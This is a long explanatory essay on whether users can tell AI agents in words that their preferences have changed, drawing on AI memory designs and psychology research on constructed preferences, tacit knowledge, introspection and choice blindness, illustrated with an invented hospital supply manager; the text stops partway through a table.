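# Whether users can state their changing preferences to an AI agent in words

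## What it takes to tell an agent that your preferences have changed

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks for a person, such as searching, writing, booking and buying, often taking many steps between instructions. Most agents adapt to their users by keeping a user model, which is whatever the system stores or infers about a user and uses to adjust its behaviour. This model can become wrong as the user's preferences change. The usual remedy is to let the user correct it in words, either by telling the agent what has changed or by editing its stored notes. That assumes the user can describe what has changed and the agent will act on the description. Both assumptions can fail, and an invented example helps to show where.

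Ruth manages supplies for a group of hospitals. Every weekday morning her AI assistant sends her a briefing on shortages, prices and new rules. For two years she has liked it long, with background, sources, figures and caveats. She asked for that at the start and praised the longer briefings afterwards. In the last few weeks she has begun to find them tiresome, but the assistant keeps sending long ones. She opens them later in the day, skims them, and sometimes closes one halfway through. If a colleague asked what was wrong with them, she couldn't say. It could be the length, the repetition, or a bad month that has nothing to do with the briefings.

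### Preferences, stated and revealed

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person prefers X to Y. Because preferences are comparative, it matters what Ruth favours long briefings over. Here, a preference means a disposition to favour one option over another, which need not be conscious or stable. This month Ruth has an emerging preference, one so new or unfinished that she may not yet have noticed or settled it.

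A stated preference is what a person says or writes that they want, and a revealed preference is what their choices or ratings imply that they want. Economists developed revealed preference partly to avoid talk of mental states; Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference through choice alone. Under the simplest rule, X is at least as good as Y for a person if they ever chose X when Y was also available. Ruth's assistant offers her one long briefing a day, and by opening it she reveals that she would rather have a long briefing than none. An agent that counts her opens as approval of the length is making a mistake, because she never had a short briefing to choose instead.

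The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two ways to interpret a person's answer when asked what they prefer. The answer could be another piece of behaviour, like a click or a purchase, or an introspective report from someone with privileged access to their own mind. A box for typing corrections makes sense mainly on the introspective reading. An explicit correction (a deliberate statement or edit meant to change the user model) should override two years of clicks only if the person has correctly identified their preference through introspection.

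### Where the user model sits

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey of the field, put the arrangement into a formula. At each step *t* the agent selects an action by a policy

$$\pi(a_t \mid s_t, h_t, p_u)$$

where $a_t$ is the action, $s_t$ the situation (the request, the output of tools), $h_t$ the agent's internal state, including any memory it has retrieved, and $p_u$ its representation of the preferences of user *u*. That representation is an estimate, $\hat{p}_u = p(D_u)$, which the agent computes from $D_u$, the data it has collected about the user. Ruth's actual preferences appear nowhere in this. When they change, the policy carries on as before until the change leaves a trace in $D_u$ and the trace alters $\hat{p}_u$.

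Current systems hold the estimate in four main forms, often several at once. The simplest is custom instructions, a standing note that the user writes. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes them as direct guidance on what the chatbot should know and how it should respond. The system infers nothing. OpenAI says that an edit to the note affects only future conversations. The instruction Ruth typed two years ago ("long and detailed, with sources") stays in force until she changes it.

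Saved memories are separate short entries, created either when the user asks for one ("remember this") or when the model classifies a remark as useful. Anthropic's assistant Claude files these entries under readable topics. According to *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, users can open a topic and edit it or ask for the change in chat. The software also has to determine how each new remark affects the existing entries. Xu and colleagues describe a memory system called Mem0 that selects one of four operations: add an entry, update one, delete one, or do nothing. If Ruth types "a bit much today", a designer could justify any of the four.

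With an inferred text profile, a background process goes through many past conversations and writes a running summary of the user. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of its current version, says the company chose this design because saved memories went stale and depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something. The background process needs no such cue, and it revises entries as time passes, so that a trip planned for July becomes a trip taken in July. That kind of change is easy to track because the date is the evidence, whereas the only evidence of Ruth's waning patience is what she writes and does.

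Such a summary is a natural-language profile when the user can read and edit it. In *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022) argued for building recommender systems on these profiles. The usual alternative was an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the user and that hardly anyone can interpret. They wanted the text to be "scrutable", meaning short and clear enough for a person to review and edit directly. One benefit they hoped for was that people could update it when their preferences changed. They also recognized that a longer profile captures more about the person but takes more effort to check. OpenAI warns that the summary visible in ChatGPT may omit details that the memory can still draw on.

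Learned parameters are the hardest form to correct. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) distinguishes adapting a model through its input, where the system gives it text about the user, from adapting the model's numerical weights. The common technique for adapting the weights is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of extra weights and adds them to a model that all users share. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) examines a per-user version, in which the system fits these extra weights to one person's data and reuses them for all that person's queries. According to Li's *User as Engram* (2026), most deployed products still keep personal facts outside the weights, as text or retrieved records. Li adds that a LoRA's effect spreads invisibly across the whole model, so nobody can point to what it did. Ruth could not find "likes long briefings" in the weights and delete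 it. She could ask for something different in each request and hope that the request outweighs the training, or wait for the next round of fitting to include her newer messages.

A user's words can reach an agent by three routes. Words in the request normally shape the current conversation. Words also enter the stored text when the user edits it or the system saves a remark. A later process can also use past conversations to write a summary or fit weights. Only an edit to the stored text leaves the user something to inspect afterwards. Because the stores overlap, correcting a preference in one can leave the old version in another. The result is an outdated preference, one the system still acts on though the user no longer holds it.

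### Four steps, and how each fails

Ruth's new preference can change tomorrow's briefing only after it has formed, she has noticed it, she has put it into words, and the system has acted on those words. *Question-Negotiation and Information-Seeking in Libraries* (Taylor, 1967) describes similar stages in a library inquirer's need. The need is unexpressed at first, perhaps "only a vague sort of dissatisfaction". It then becomes a conscious but rambling description, then a formal statement, and finally a question that the inquirer has recast to suit what the library's files can deliver. Taylor was writing about needs for information, which are not quite preferences. His inquirers could also count on a librarian skilled at working back from the question to the need, whereas Ruth by default has only a text box.

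Suppose first that Ruth has not yet formed a preference. On some mornings the long briefing irritates her, and on others she is glad of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in a person's preferences that reflection can close in only one way, because a complete ordering already lies behind them, from gaps that could close in several ways. If Ruth's gap is of the second kind, she will still answer when asked "long or short?" But her answer will be a constructed preference, one she works out when asked, and next week she might work out a different one. An agent that records her answer as settled has replaced an outdated preference with one she has not finished forming.

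A user may also have formed a new preference without noticing it. She would choose a short briefing over a long one nearly every time if someone showed her both, but nobody does. The long briefings irritate her, and she blames poor sleep and a difficult supplier. The correction page may work perfectly, but she never opens it because she doesn't know there is anything to correct.

A user may also notice that her preferences have changed but describe the change badly. Suppose she is tired of background that repeats from one daily briefing to the next, and she types "shorter, please". The agent halves everything, including the price figures she reads first, so it follows her instruction but makes the briefing worse. Part of the trouble is that her knowledge is tacit. She could cross out the right paragraphs on a printed briefing without being able to state the rule she was using.

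Even an accurate statement of a changed preference leaves a lot open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who used to like mustard brand A best, then B, then C, and now likes C better than A. This doesn't settle where B goes, because the new order could be C, A, B or C, B, A. Similarly, Ruth might once have ranked the full briefing first, the full briefing without background second, and a single page third. She now says, truthfully, that she prefers the single page to the full briefing. If the news doesn't fit on a page one morning, the agent can't tell from her statement which of the other two formats she would prefer.

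The cause of the change also matters. The encyclopedia's entry distinguishes preferences that change because a belief has changed from those that change because a basic evaluation has. If Ruth is tired of background only because she now knows it, she will want it back when an unfamiliar drug runs short. If her taste has changed, she won't, and an agent can't tell from "Shorter, please" which is the case.

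Finally, she may word the request correctly and see no lasting effect. Suppose she writes, "Leave out background you have already given me this month, and keep all the figures." The system follows this in the next briefing but not in the one after. It may not have saved the instruction beyond that conversation, or it may have saved it beside an older entry, "prefers long, detailed briefings", and retrieved the older one. Or a background process may have rebuilt her profile from two years of chats in which she mostly praised length. The system can also apply the instruction too broadly and cut the background from her contract reviews, where she still wants all of it.

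In each of these cases, Ruth receives the same thing in her inbox the next day, or something no better. The cases are also hard to tell apart in the agent's records. An unformed preference and an unnoticed one both leave a log with no corrections, but so does a satisfied user, so a lack of corrections is weak evidence that the user model is still right. The cases also need different fixes. A better memory system does not help with a preference Ruth has not noticed, and if the system loses her correction, reminding her to review her settings will not solve the problem.

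The chance of failure also compounds across the steps. If each of the four steps succeeded nine times in ten (a made-up figure, and a generous one for Ruth), all four would succeed only about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Real cases are less orderly. Taylor presented his levels as convenient points along a continuum, and regarded an inquiry as a description of an area of doubt, open to negotiation, whereas conventional search treated it as a command. Telling an agent about a changed preference is probably similar. Ruth might start to type a complaint about length, see that it isn't quite true, and only then find out what she minds. In that case, putting the complaint into words helps her notice her preference, and possibly helps form it.

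### When nobody checks the result

A tiresome briefing wastes ten minutes of Ruth's time, and she sees the problem every morning. She would have no such daily check on an agent that acts without supervision. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. Before anyone looks, the agent buys a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have wanted to avoid but never ruled out. Ellis and Huang, both economists, treat this as a new form of an old problem in their field, how to get an agent to serve the person who hired it. Economists usually worry that the agent has aims of its own, but this agent has none, and the harm comes from what the traveller left out of the instruction.

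The traveller's preferences do not change in that example. The problem is harder when they change over time. A user might have taken the cheapest fare for years, whatever the layover, but now have a back that hurts on long journeys. The stored entry, "always books the cheapest flight", was accurate when the system wrote it and is supported by many past purchases. The agent may go wrong even without an instruction from this user, because it can treat the entry in its user model as one.

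An entry also carries over to settings other than the one where it arose. In August 2026, Anthropic gave its task-performing agent, Cowork, the same memory that its chat assistant uses. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* presents this as a way to spare users from explaining themselves again. It does, but it also means that a preference Ruth once expressed about her morning reading could shape a document that an agent drafts for her board.

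One safeguard is for the agent to ask. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To prevent this, the assistant should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user intends, and ask clarifying questions where needed. A question would save the files, because the user knows they should stay, and it would probably save the traveller from the layover. It would help Ruth less, because if the agent asked her this month whether she would like shorter briefings, she could only say that she isn't sure.

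## Why a preference may not be available in words

When Ruth says she isn't sure whether she wants shorter briefings, she may have no settled preference to report, or she may have one that she can't put into words. Psychologists who study decisions have argued since the 1970s that people often work out a preference only when someone asks for it. Separately, some philosophers and sociologists of knowledge hold that people know a good deal that they cannot say.

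### Preferences that take shape when someone asks

Much of economics assumes that a chooser already knows what she wants. *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* (Bettman, Luce and Payne, 2006), a survey first published in 1998, describes this chooser as having well-defined preferences that do not depend on how the options are described or how she is asked. If Ruth were like this, her assistant could ask her to choose between briefings, rate them or put a price on them, and every method would give the same ranking.

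The best-known evidence against this picture is the preference reversal, in which a person ranks two options one way by choosing and the opposite way by pricing. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), recounts an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, with chips worth 25 cents each. One pair of bets looked like this:

- Bet H, with a high chance of winning: 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips, and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24.
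- Bet L, with a low chance of winning: 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips, and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5.

On average the two bets pay the same number of chips:

$$H:\ \tfrac{11}{12}(12)-\tfrac{1}{12}(24)=9 \qquad\qquad L:\ \tfrac{2}{12}(79)-\tfrac{10}{12}(5)=9$$

Each gambler first chose between two bets, H and L, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, yet 88% put a higher price on L, including 87% of those who had chosen H.

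To see why this is awkward for the older picture, write $H \succ L$ for choosing H over L, and $C_H$ and $C_L$ for the two selling prices. A reversal is the combination $H \succ L$ and $C_L > C_H$. If each price were exactly what the bet was worth to the gambler, she would be indifferent (written $\sim$) between the bet and that sum, and her answers would run

$$C_H \sim H \succ L \sim C_L$$

Some people choose a bet with a likely small win (H) over one with an unlikely large win (L), yet put a higher price on L. If those prices reflected their preferences, they would prefer the smaller sum of money to the larger. So either their preferences are circular, or pricing and choosing do not measure the same thing. Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated these explanations by offering people a fixed sum between their two prices. Someone who priced L above that sum but chose the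 sum over L had overpriced L. Only about 10% of the reversals were circular. The other 90% came from a mismatch between pricing and choosing, most often because people overpriced L.

Slovic's explanation is that the form of the answer changes what people attend to. A person naming a price starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards, so the 79 chips strongly influence her price. Reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were non-monetary, such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two. When people choose, they favour the option they can give a good reason for. In a problem about two road-safety programmes, 67% of people chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, and their figures implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

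The experiments in Slovic's review compare choices, prices, ratings and matches. Extending their results to descriptions in words is an inference, but it seems reasonable because a description is another form of answer. If people give extra weight to whatever is in dollars when they name a price, they may well give extra weight to whatever is easy to put into words when they describe a preference. For example, a user can easily say "shorter" but would find it harder to come up with "less of the background I read on Tuesday, unless the drug is new to me."

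The economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen reasons why the effect might not matter to economics and designed experiments to discredit it, but the reversals persisted. Slovic concluded that people facing an important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar decision construct their preferences on the spot rather than reading them off a "master list". His examples include choosing jobs, homes and surgical treatments. A morning briefing matters less than these, and Ruth has read about five hundred long ones. But she has no experience of the short one, which is the option her assistant would be asking about.

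People construct their preferences to varying degrees. In 1991 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a range of positions on what people bring to a question about their values. At one end is a philosophy of articulated values, in which people have an answer ready for almost any question and the researcher need only ask clearly. At the other is a philosophy of basic values, in which people hold a few general values and must derive specific ones from them. Fischhoff thought people were most likely to have ready answers about familiar, simple matters whose consequences they had experienced. Burrows and Brown (1991), in *Eliciting Values In Health Services Research*, described a similar "continuum of philosophies" in health research and observed that a discipline's place on it shaped its study designs and often its conclusions.

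Emerging preferences probably lie towards the basic end, since the person has had little practice with them and has not yet experienced the results. Fischhoff (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, writes that people cannot know what they want in all possible situations and must look for cues in a world that may be indifferent, helpful or manipulative. The prompt "Would you like shorter briefings?" is one such cue. Fischhoff (2005) treats articulating a specific value from basic ones and expressing it publicly as different parts of an evaluation. The view that preferences are constructed casts most doubt on the first part, since Ruth may clearly express a preference that the question helped to produce.

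This changes how questions should be asked. Slovic borrows a comparison in which survey designers are architects who help build a defensible answer, whereas older practice treated them as archaeologists uncovering one. He also cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean on informed consent. If a patient forms her preference while the doctor is explaining the options, the doctor helps form it. The doctor should do so knowingly but without dominating her, though MacLean offered no simple rules for this. An assistant that asks Ruth about length but never mentions repetition is in the doctor's position, on a much smaller matter.

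### Preferences that exist before anyone asks

According to Slovic, experimenters eventually made preference reversals disappear in market settings by using repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. To the constructive camp, this shows how much pressure is needed to get consistent answers from people. But it also fits a rival theory from Plott, the economist who had set out to discredit the reversals. His *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which says that people have consistent preferences but do not fully know them at first, and discover them through practice if they get feedback and have something at stake. On this view, early choices are impulsive, and later ones reflect what the person wanted all along.

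The market experiments cannot show which of these readings is right. A market that charges people for inconsistency gives them a reason to make their answers consistent, regardless of what they want. Their later answers could reflect preferences they discovered, or habits they learned from the penalties.

Itamar Simonson, a marketing scholar known for demonstrating constructed preferences, argued in 2008 that researchers had exaggerated construction by using tasks well suited to producing it. He also proposed that people have inherent preferences. *The Synthesis of Preference* (Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, 2008) quotes his definition of these as stable components or dispositions that reside in a person over an extended period, "even before being tested". His example was a pillow that he liked immediately. The paper adds the example of a child who has never eaten chocolate. She may already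 have a disposition towards sweet foods, which shows when she tastes chocolate and broccoli for the first time and prefers the chocolate.

Inherent preferences are too easy to invoke after the fact. Whenever a person likes something immediately, a theorist can say that it activated a dormant disposition. Kivetz and colleagues are sympathetic to Simonson, but they ask whether something in the shop that the person didn't notice could have produced the attraction, and they admit that the claim is currently hard to test. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply to Simonson, objects that the notion of an "inherent" preference is unclear and that stable preferences are compatible with construction, since a person can construct the same preference more than once. Bettman, Luce and Payne had themselves written in 1998 that people have firm and stable preferences for some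 objects.

So few people on either side hold the pure position, and the live disagreement is about proportions. One model that Kivetz and his co-authors discuss, from Tversky and Simonson, writes the value of an option $x$ within a set of options $S$ as

$$V(x,S) = v(x) + \theta\, g(x,S)$$

Here $v(x)$ is the value the option has for the person regardless of what else is on offer, $g(x,S)$ is the value it gets from the surrounding options, and $\theta$ sets how much those options count. Suppose Ruth's assistant asks her to choose between a one-page briefing and a twelve-page one, and later between a one-page briefing and a three-page one. Her answers reflect $V$ each time. If $\theta$ is close to zero, the comparison hardly matters and the assistant can take either answer as a guide to $v$, but if $\theta$ is large, her answers mostly reflect which options the assistant showed her.

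Kivetz and his colleagues also suggest that the stable part of a preference may be a disposition toward broad qualities such as comfort or speed, which people translate into particular features when they choose. Ruth could then have a firm and lasting wish not to waste her mornings, but no preference between 400 and 900 words. She would answer a question about her aims more reliably than one about a word limit, but settings pages mostly have users specify particulars like the word limit.

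These theories predict different answers when someone is asked to describe a new preference. Suppose the assistant asks Ruth in March what sort of briefing she wants, sends her one-page briefings for a month, and asks again in April. If she constructs her preference each time, her answer will depend on the question in both months. She will talk about length if the assistant asks for a word limit, and about repetition if it asks which paragraphs to drop. If Plott is right, her March answer will be poor, but by April her answers will agree however the assistant phrases the question, because she has had practice and has had to do without a figure she needed. If Simonson is right, she may have nothing useful to say in March, but the first one-page briefing will seem right or wrong to her as soon as she reads it.

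Even this trial would not settle the argument, because a month of short briefings could give Ruth a taste for them. Under all of these theories, the assistant should not treat the March description as final, but the theories differ on which of the four steps has failed. Constructivists would say the preference has not finished forming, whereas Plott and Simonson would say it exists but Ruth has not yet noticed it.

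### Knowledge that people cannot say

Neither side of that dispute gives much attention to a person who knows she has a preference but can't describe it. Discussions of this case usually start with Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he began from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a face they know among thousands, but usually can't say how. Polanyi then considered a police method in which a witness chooses matching noses, mouths and other features from a set of pictures until they make a fair likeness. This lets the witness convey much of what she couldn't describe, though she still can't say how she matches a picture to her memory.

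*Value-based requirements engineering*, a paper on designing software around people's values, extends the idea from faces to values. It treats values as tacit knowledge, which people recognise when they meet it but find hard to put into words beforehand. When Ruth crosses things out on a printed briefing, her marks work like the witness's selections.

Tacit knowledge can make the third step, putting the preference into words, difficult. But the first step must already have succeeded, because Ruth can't tacitly know a preference she doesn't have. A rough way to tell the cases apart is to have her mark up the same printed briefing twice, some weeks apart. If she crosses out much the same paragraphs both times but explains her choices differently, she probably has a preference that she words badly. If she crosses out different paragraphs, she may not have a settled preference at all. The test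 is imperfect, since she might remember her earlier marks or have changed her mind in between. Her explanations alone would be a worse guide, because people readily give plausible reasons that may not be the real ones, as Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977.

Polanyi's phrase covers several different obstacles. The sociologist Harry Collins sorted them into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010):

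- Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but don't, because of how they stand to one another. They may be keeping a secret, may not realise what the listener needs to hear, or may not recognise that they know it. Some of it they can convey only by pointing.
- Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body. A cyclist keeps her balance without knowing the physics of it. A scientist could write the physics down, but reading it would not teach anyone to ride.
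- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part. Riding in traffic requires it, because a cyclist must know how drivers in that city treat one another, and the conventions shift with the setting.

Most preferences about how an agent should do its work look relational. Ruth's dislike of repeated background is easy to put into words. A colleague who watched her read for a week might say, "You skip whatever was in yesterday's," and she would agree at once. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) provides evidence that this also happens with weightier matters. In three studies, people listed their objectives for a decision that mattered to them, and they consistently left out nearly half of the objectives they later identified as relevant. The missing objectives were easy enough to word, but the participants had not thought of them.

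Somatic preferences, which a person judges with her body, are rarer in office work but common elsewhere. An engineer could measure how firm she likes a mattress or how sharply she wants a car to brake, even if she could never state it herself. She needs to try the setting and say "more" or "less". An agent that controls a thermostat or a car will meet these preferences more often than one that writes briefings.

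One person's preference cannot be collective in Collins's sense, but it may rest on collective knowledge. Ruth may want her board papers to sound properly serious, and she absorbed her sense of what counts as serious from years among hospital managers. Research on inarticulate taste mostly concerns this shared part. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measure an articulability gap, the part of people's shared judgments that a trained model can predict but written criteria cannot. Their equation puts personal preference in the same term as noise. They also decline to claim that the gap is tacit knowledge in Polanyi's or Collins's sense. A large gap in what readers collectively admire is therefore weak evidence of whether Ruth can describe what she likes.

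An agent most needs to distinguish a preference that someone has not yet put into words from one that nobody could. If a user says "I can't explain it", that is only weak evidence that nobody could. *In Search of Value Literacy* (Satterfield, 2001) attributes people's difficulty in voicing environmental values to a shortage of ways to express them, not to a lack of values. A list of possible objectives, a better vocabulary or a patient questioner of the sort Taylor described in libraries may be enough to help. Much also depends on what the listener knows. An assistant with last Thursday's briefing on file can learn a good deal from "Like last Thursday's, but without the second half", though a stranger would learn nothing. Ruth can point to what she means in a few words even when she can't define it.

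### Features that need more than a question

A person can usually state part of what she wants but not the rest. A distinction from economics, though drawn for another purpose, helps to sort the parts. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated search qualities, which a buyer can check before buying, from experience qualities, which she learns only by using the product. She can inspect the style of a dress in the shop, but she has to eat tinned tuna to find out how it tastes. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which a buyer cannot readily judge even after using the product. A patient whose appendix has been removed, for example, may never know whether the operation was necessary.

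Nelson's buyer knows she wants tuna that tastes good, but has difficulty finding the right tin. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) applies the distinction to the buyer's knowledge of her own preferences. This is part of CoPref, its model of users who begin a conversation without fully formed preferences. A user can state her preference on a search feature, such as price or size, as soon as someone asks. She needs to see examples before she can state one on an experience feature. She needs an explanation for a credence feature, because she lacks the knowledge to have a view. For example, few shoppers can say whether they prefer viscose or lyocell until someone tells them how the fabrics differ.

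The same briefing has features of each type. Ruth can say that she wants it before eight o'clock, so the assistant only needs to ask. She probably can't say how much background she wants until she has compared two or three versions. She may need an explanation before she can say how early the assistant should warn her of a possible shortage, since earlier warnings bring more false alarms and someone has to tell her roughly how many. A feature's type also depends on the person. Ruth has managed supplies for years and may already have a firm view on false alarms, while a new deputy would need the explanation. An assistant therefore can't keep one fixed list of which features to ask about and which to demonstrate.

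In Nelson's original distinction, the buyer had to eat the tuna to judge it, and a picture would not have helped. The new use loses some of this, because examples on a screen can replace experience only when they show the feature in question. Ruth could judge length and layout from two sample briefings shown side by side, but she would notice repetition only after reading one briefing after another for several days. Repetition may be what bothers her, and an example would have to last about a week to show it.

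Another risk, which goes back to MacLean's doctor, is that an explanation may shape what the shopper wants. An agent that explains two fabrics by their feel will tend to make a shopper care about feel, and one that explains them by the water used in making them may make a shopper care about water. Saracay and her co-authors describe a suitable explanation as unlocking a preference, and their model gives each simulated user a target item whose features determine what the user wants, so there is always a preference to unlock. With a real shopper, nobody can check whether the preference existed before the explanation or came from it.

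## Laboratory tests of whether people know what drives their choices

Psychologists can test whether the reasons a person gives for a choice are the ones that produced it, even when nobody can tell whether the preference existed beforehand. They control what people see, record what they choose, ask them why, and compare the answers with the choices. If people are bad at identifying their reasons, an agent has little reason to trust a typed explanation over a log of clicks. The most famous experiments suggest that people are very bad at it. Some newer experiments with better measurement find that people do much better, but under conditions that Ruth would rarely meet.

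### Reasons that do not match the causes

The case against self-knowledge usually starts with Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Posing as consumer researchers, they asked passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, none of the 52 participants mentioned position, and when the interviewer suggested it, virtually all of them denied that it had affected their choice.

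In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered quick questions, such as naming a detergent. Students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. When the experimenters asked about the word pairs directly, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. This wasn't good evidence of insight, because for some words far more students reported an influence than had probably been influenced.

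Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their responses by working out what would plausibly cause them, without looking inward. Their explanations are right when the real cause is plausible. A stocking's knit is a plausible reason to like it, unlike its place on a table. Ruth's poor sleep and difficult supplier are plausible reasons to be irritable in the morning, so on this theory she would blame them whether or not they were the cause.

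Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested the theory by having women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job. The experimenters varied five facts in the file, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and reported how each fact had affected their ratings. Observers who never saw the file guessed the effects from one-line descriptions. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the observers' guesses correlated 0.98 with them. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations ran from −0.31 to 0.14, and the observers' guesses were about as inaccurate.

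The task was unusual, which makes this result weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it seems. Each reader saw only one version of the file, so the "true effect" of the coffee spill was a difference between two groups of readers. To report it correctly, readers had to know how they would have rated the same woman without the spill, a comparison they never made. The correlations were also calculated from group averages for five facts, so they show little about any individual reader.

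*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) also argued that the 1977 review of earlier research was selective, and that demand characteristics, cues about what the experimenter wants to hear, undermined the new data. It rejected the comparison with observers as well. A driver who knows she stopped because the light was red will give the same explanation as a bystander, but their agreement doesn't show that she lacks access to her reasons.

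Nisbett and Wilson had themselves acknowledged that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also conceded that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that the studies could not show that people would fail if alerted beforehand to watch their own thinking. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson accepted in 2002 that the original claims had gone too far.

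### Explaining a choice one did not make

The 1977 experiments could show that a group of people gave wrong reasons, but not that any particular person did. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues used a card trick to test individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed the person the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of these trials, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected photograph instead.

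Participants immediately noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps. Including those who said later that they had noticed something, the total was no more than 26%. Swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to spot. People explained the choices they hadn't made with as much detail, feeling and confidence as the choices they had. Some praised features that only the substituted face had, so their reasons could not have produced the original choice. A few praised the smile of a woman who wasn't smiling, evidently because they were still describing the face they had picked.

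The researchers called this choice blindness. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, tested for it in a supermarket. Shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, chose one, and then sampled their "choice" again from a container whose contents the experimenters had switched. They detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* applied the method to investments and pensions. It reports that in earlier studies many people missed the switch even when researchers took attention, engagement and social effects into account.

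These results are good evidence that a fluent and confident explanation can be false, but weaker evidence that most explanations are. Johansson and colleagues could not distinguish the reasons participants gave for real choices from those they gave for swapped ones, and they point out that a radical reader might therefore suspect both. But mostly true reports can sound like mostly invented ones. The choice between two strangers' faces also had low stakes, and a participant may have liked both.

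The more practical worry is that users may confirm an agent's mistakes about their preferences. Suppose the assistant wrongly notes "You prefer detailed background" and asks Ruth whether that is right. If choice blindness extends to such notes, she may agree and even give a reason, and the assistant will treat its own error as an explicit correction from her.

### When giving reasons changes the answer

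Asking people to explain a preference can also change it. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five strawberry jams. According to JoVE, which publishes videos of scientific methods, trained tasters had ranked these jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, while the rest wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The ratings of the students who analyzed the jams had a correlation of only 0.11 with the trained tasters' ratings, compared with 0.55 for the other students.

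In a second study, 243 students chose among university courses. Those who analysed their reasons made choices that matched expert opinion less closely, and so did those who evaluated every attribute of every course. Wilson and Schooler thought that giving reasons draws attention to poor criteria, while rating everything makes the options seem more alike. A correction box might also draw attention to poor criteria. If Ruth has to explain herself, she may settle on length because it is easy to name, and then start judging her briefings by it.

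The jam study is widely cited as showing the dangers of thinking, a reputation the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks consider undeserved. In The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, they point out that the students' reasons agreed closely with their own ratings, so the students were at least consistent. Tastes are also unusually hard to put into words, and most of the students had tasted all five jams before writing anything. In an early version of the study, students who wrote their reasons right after tasting each jam agreed more with the experts, but there were only five of them.

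The experts' ranking is also a questionable standard, because a student who enjoys the 44th-ranked jam has not made a mistake about her own preferences. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) allowed that the attitudes people form after giving reasons might even be better informed, though they suspected that the change often does harm.

A related but bolder claim, that people choose best when distracted from the decision altogether, has held up poorly. Newell and Shanks describe an experiment with almost 400 participants in which about 60% picked the "best" option whether they deliberated or did puzzles instead. This doesn't directly challenge the jam result, but the same line of work also found evidence of self-knowledge. When researchers asked people how important each feature of a car was to them, most had chosen the car that their own ratings predicted.

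### How to measure self-insight

A more exact method builds on comparing importance ratings with choices. In this method, an attribute weight is how much one feature of the options counts in a person's choices. Self-insight is how closely the reasons or weights a person reports match those inferred from their choices.

The researcher has someone choose between many pairs of options that vary on the same attributes. The simplest model gives option A a value

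$$V_A=\sum_j w_j x_{Aj}$$

where $x_{Aj}$ is how well A does on attribute *j* and $w_j$ is the weight of that attribute. People don't choose with perfect consistency, so the model makes A more likely the further its value exceeds B's:

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(V_A-V_B)}}$$

A large $\beta$ means the person nearly always chooses the higher-value option. Software then finds the weights that best account for the person's choices. Afterwards the person reports their weights, and the researcher correlates these with the fitted weights.

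Suppose Ruth had made a hundred choices between sample briefings, with these invented results:

| Attribute | Weight from her choices | Weight she reports |
|---|---|---|
| No repeated background | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Price figures | 0.6 | 0.8 |
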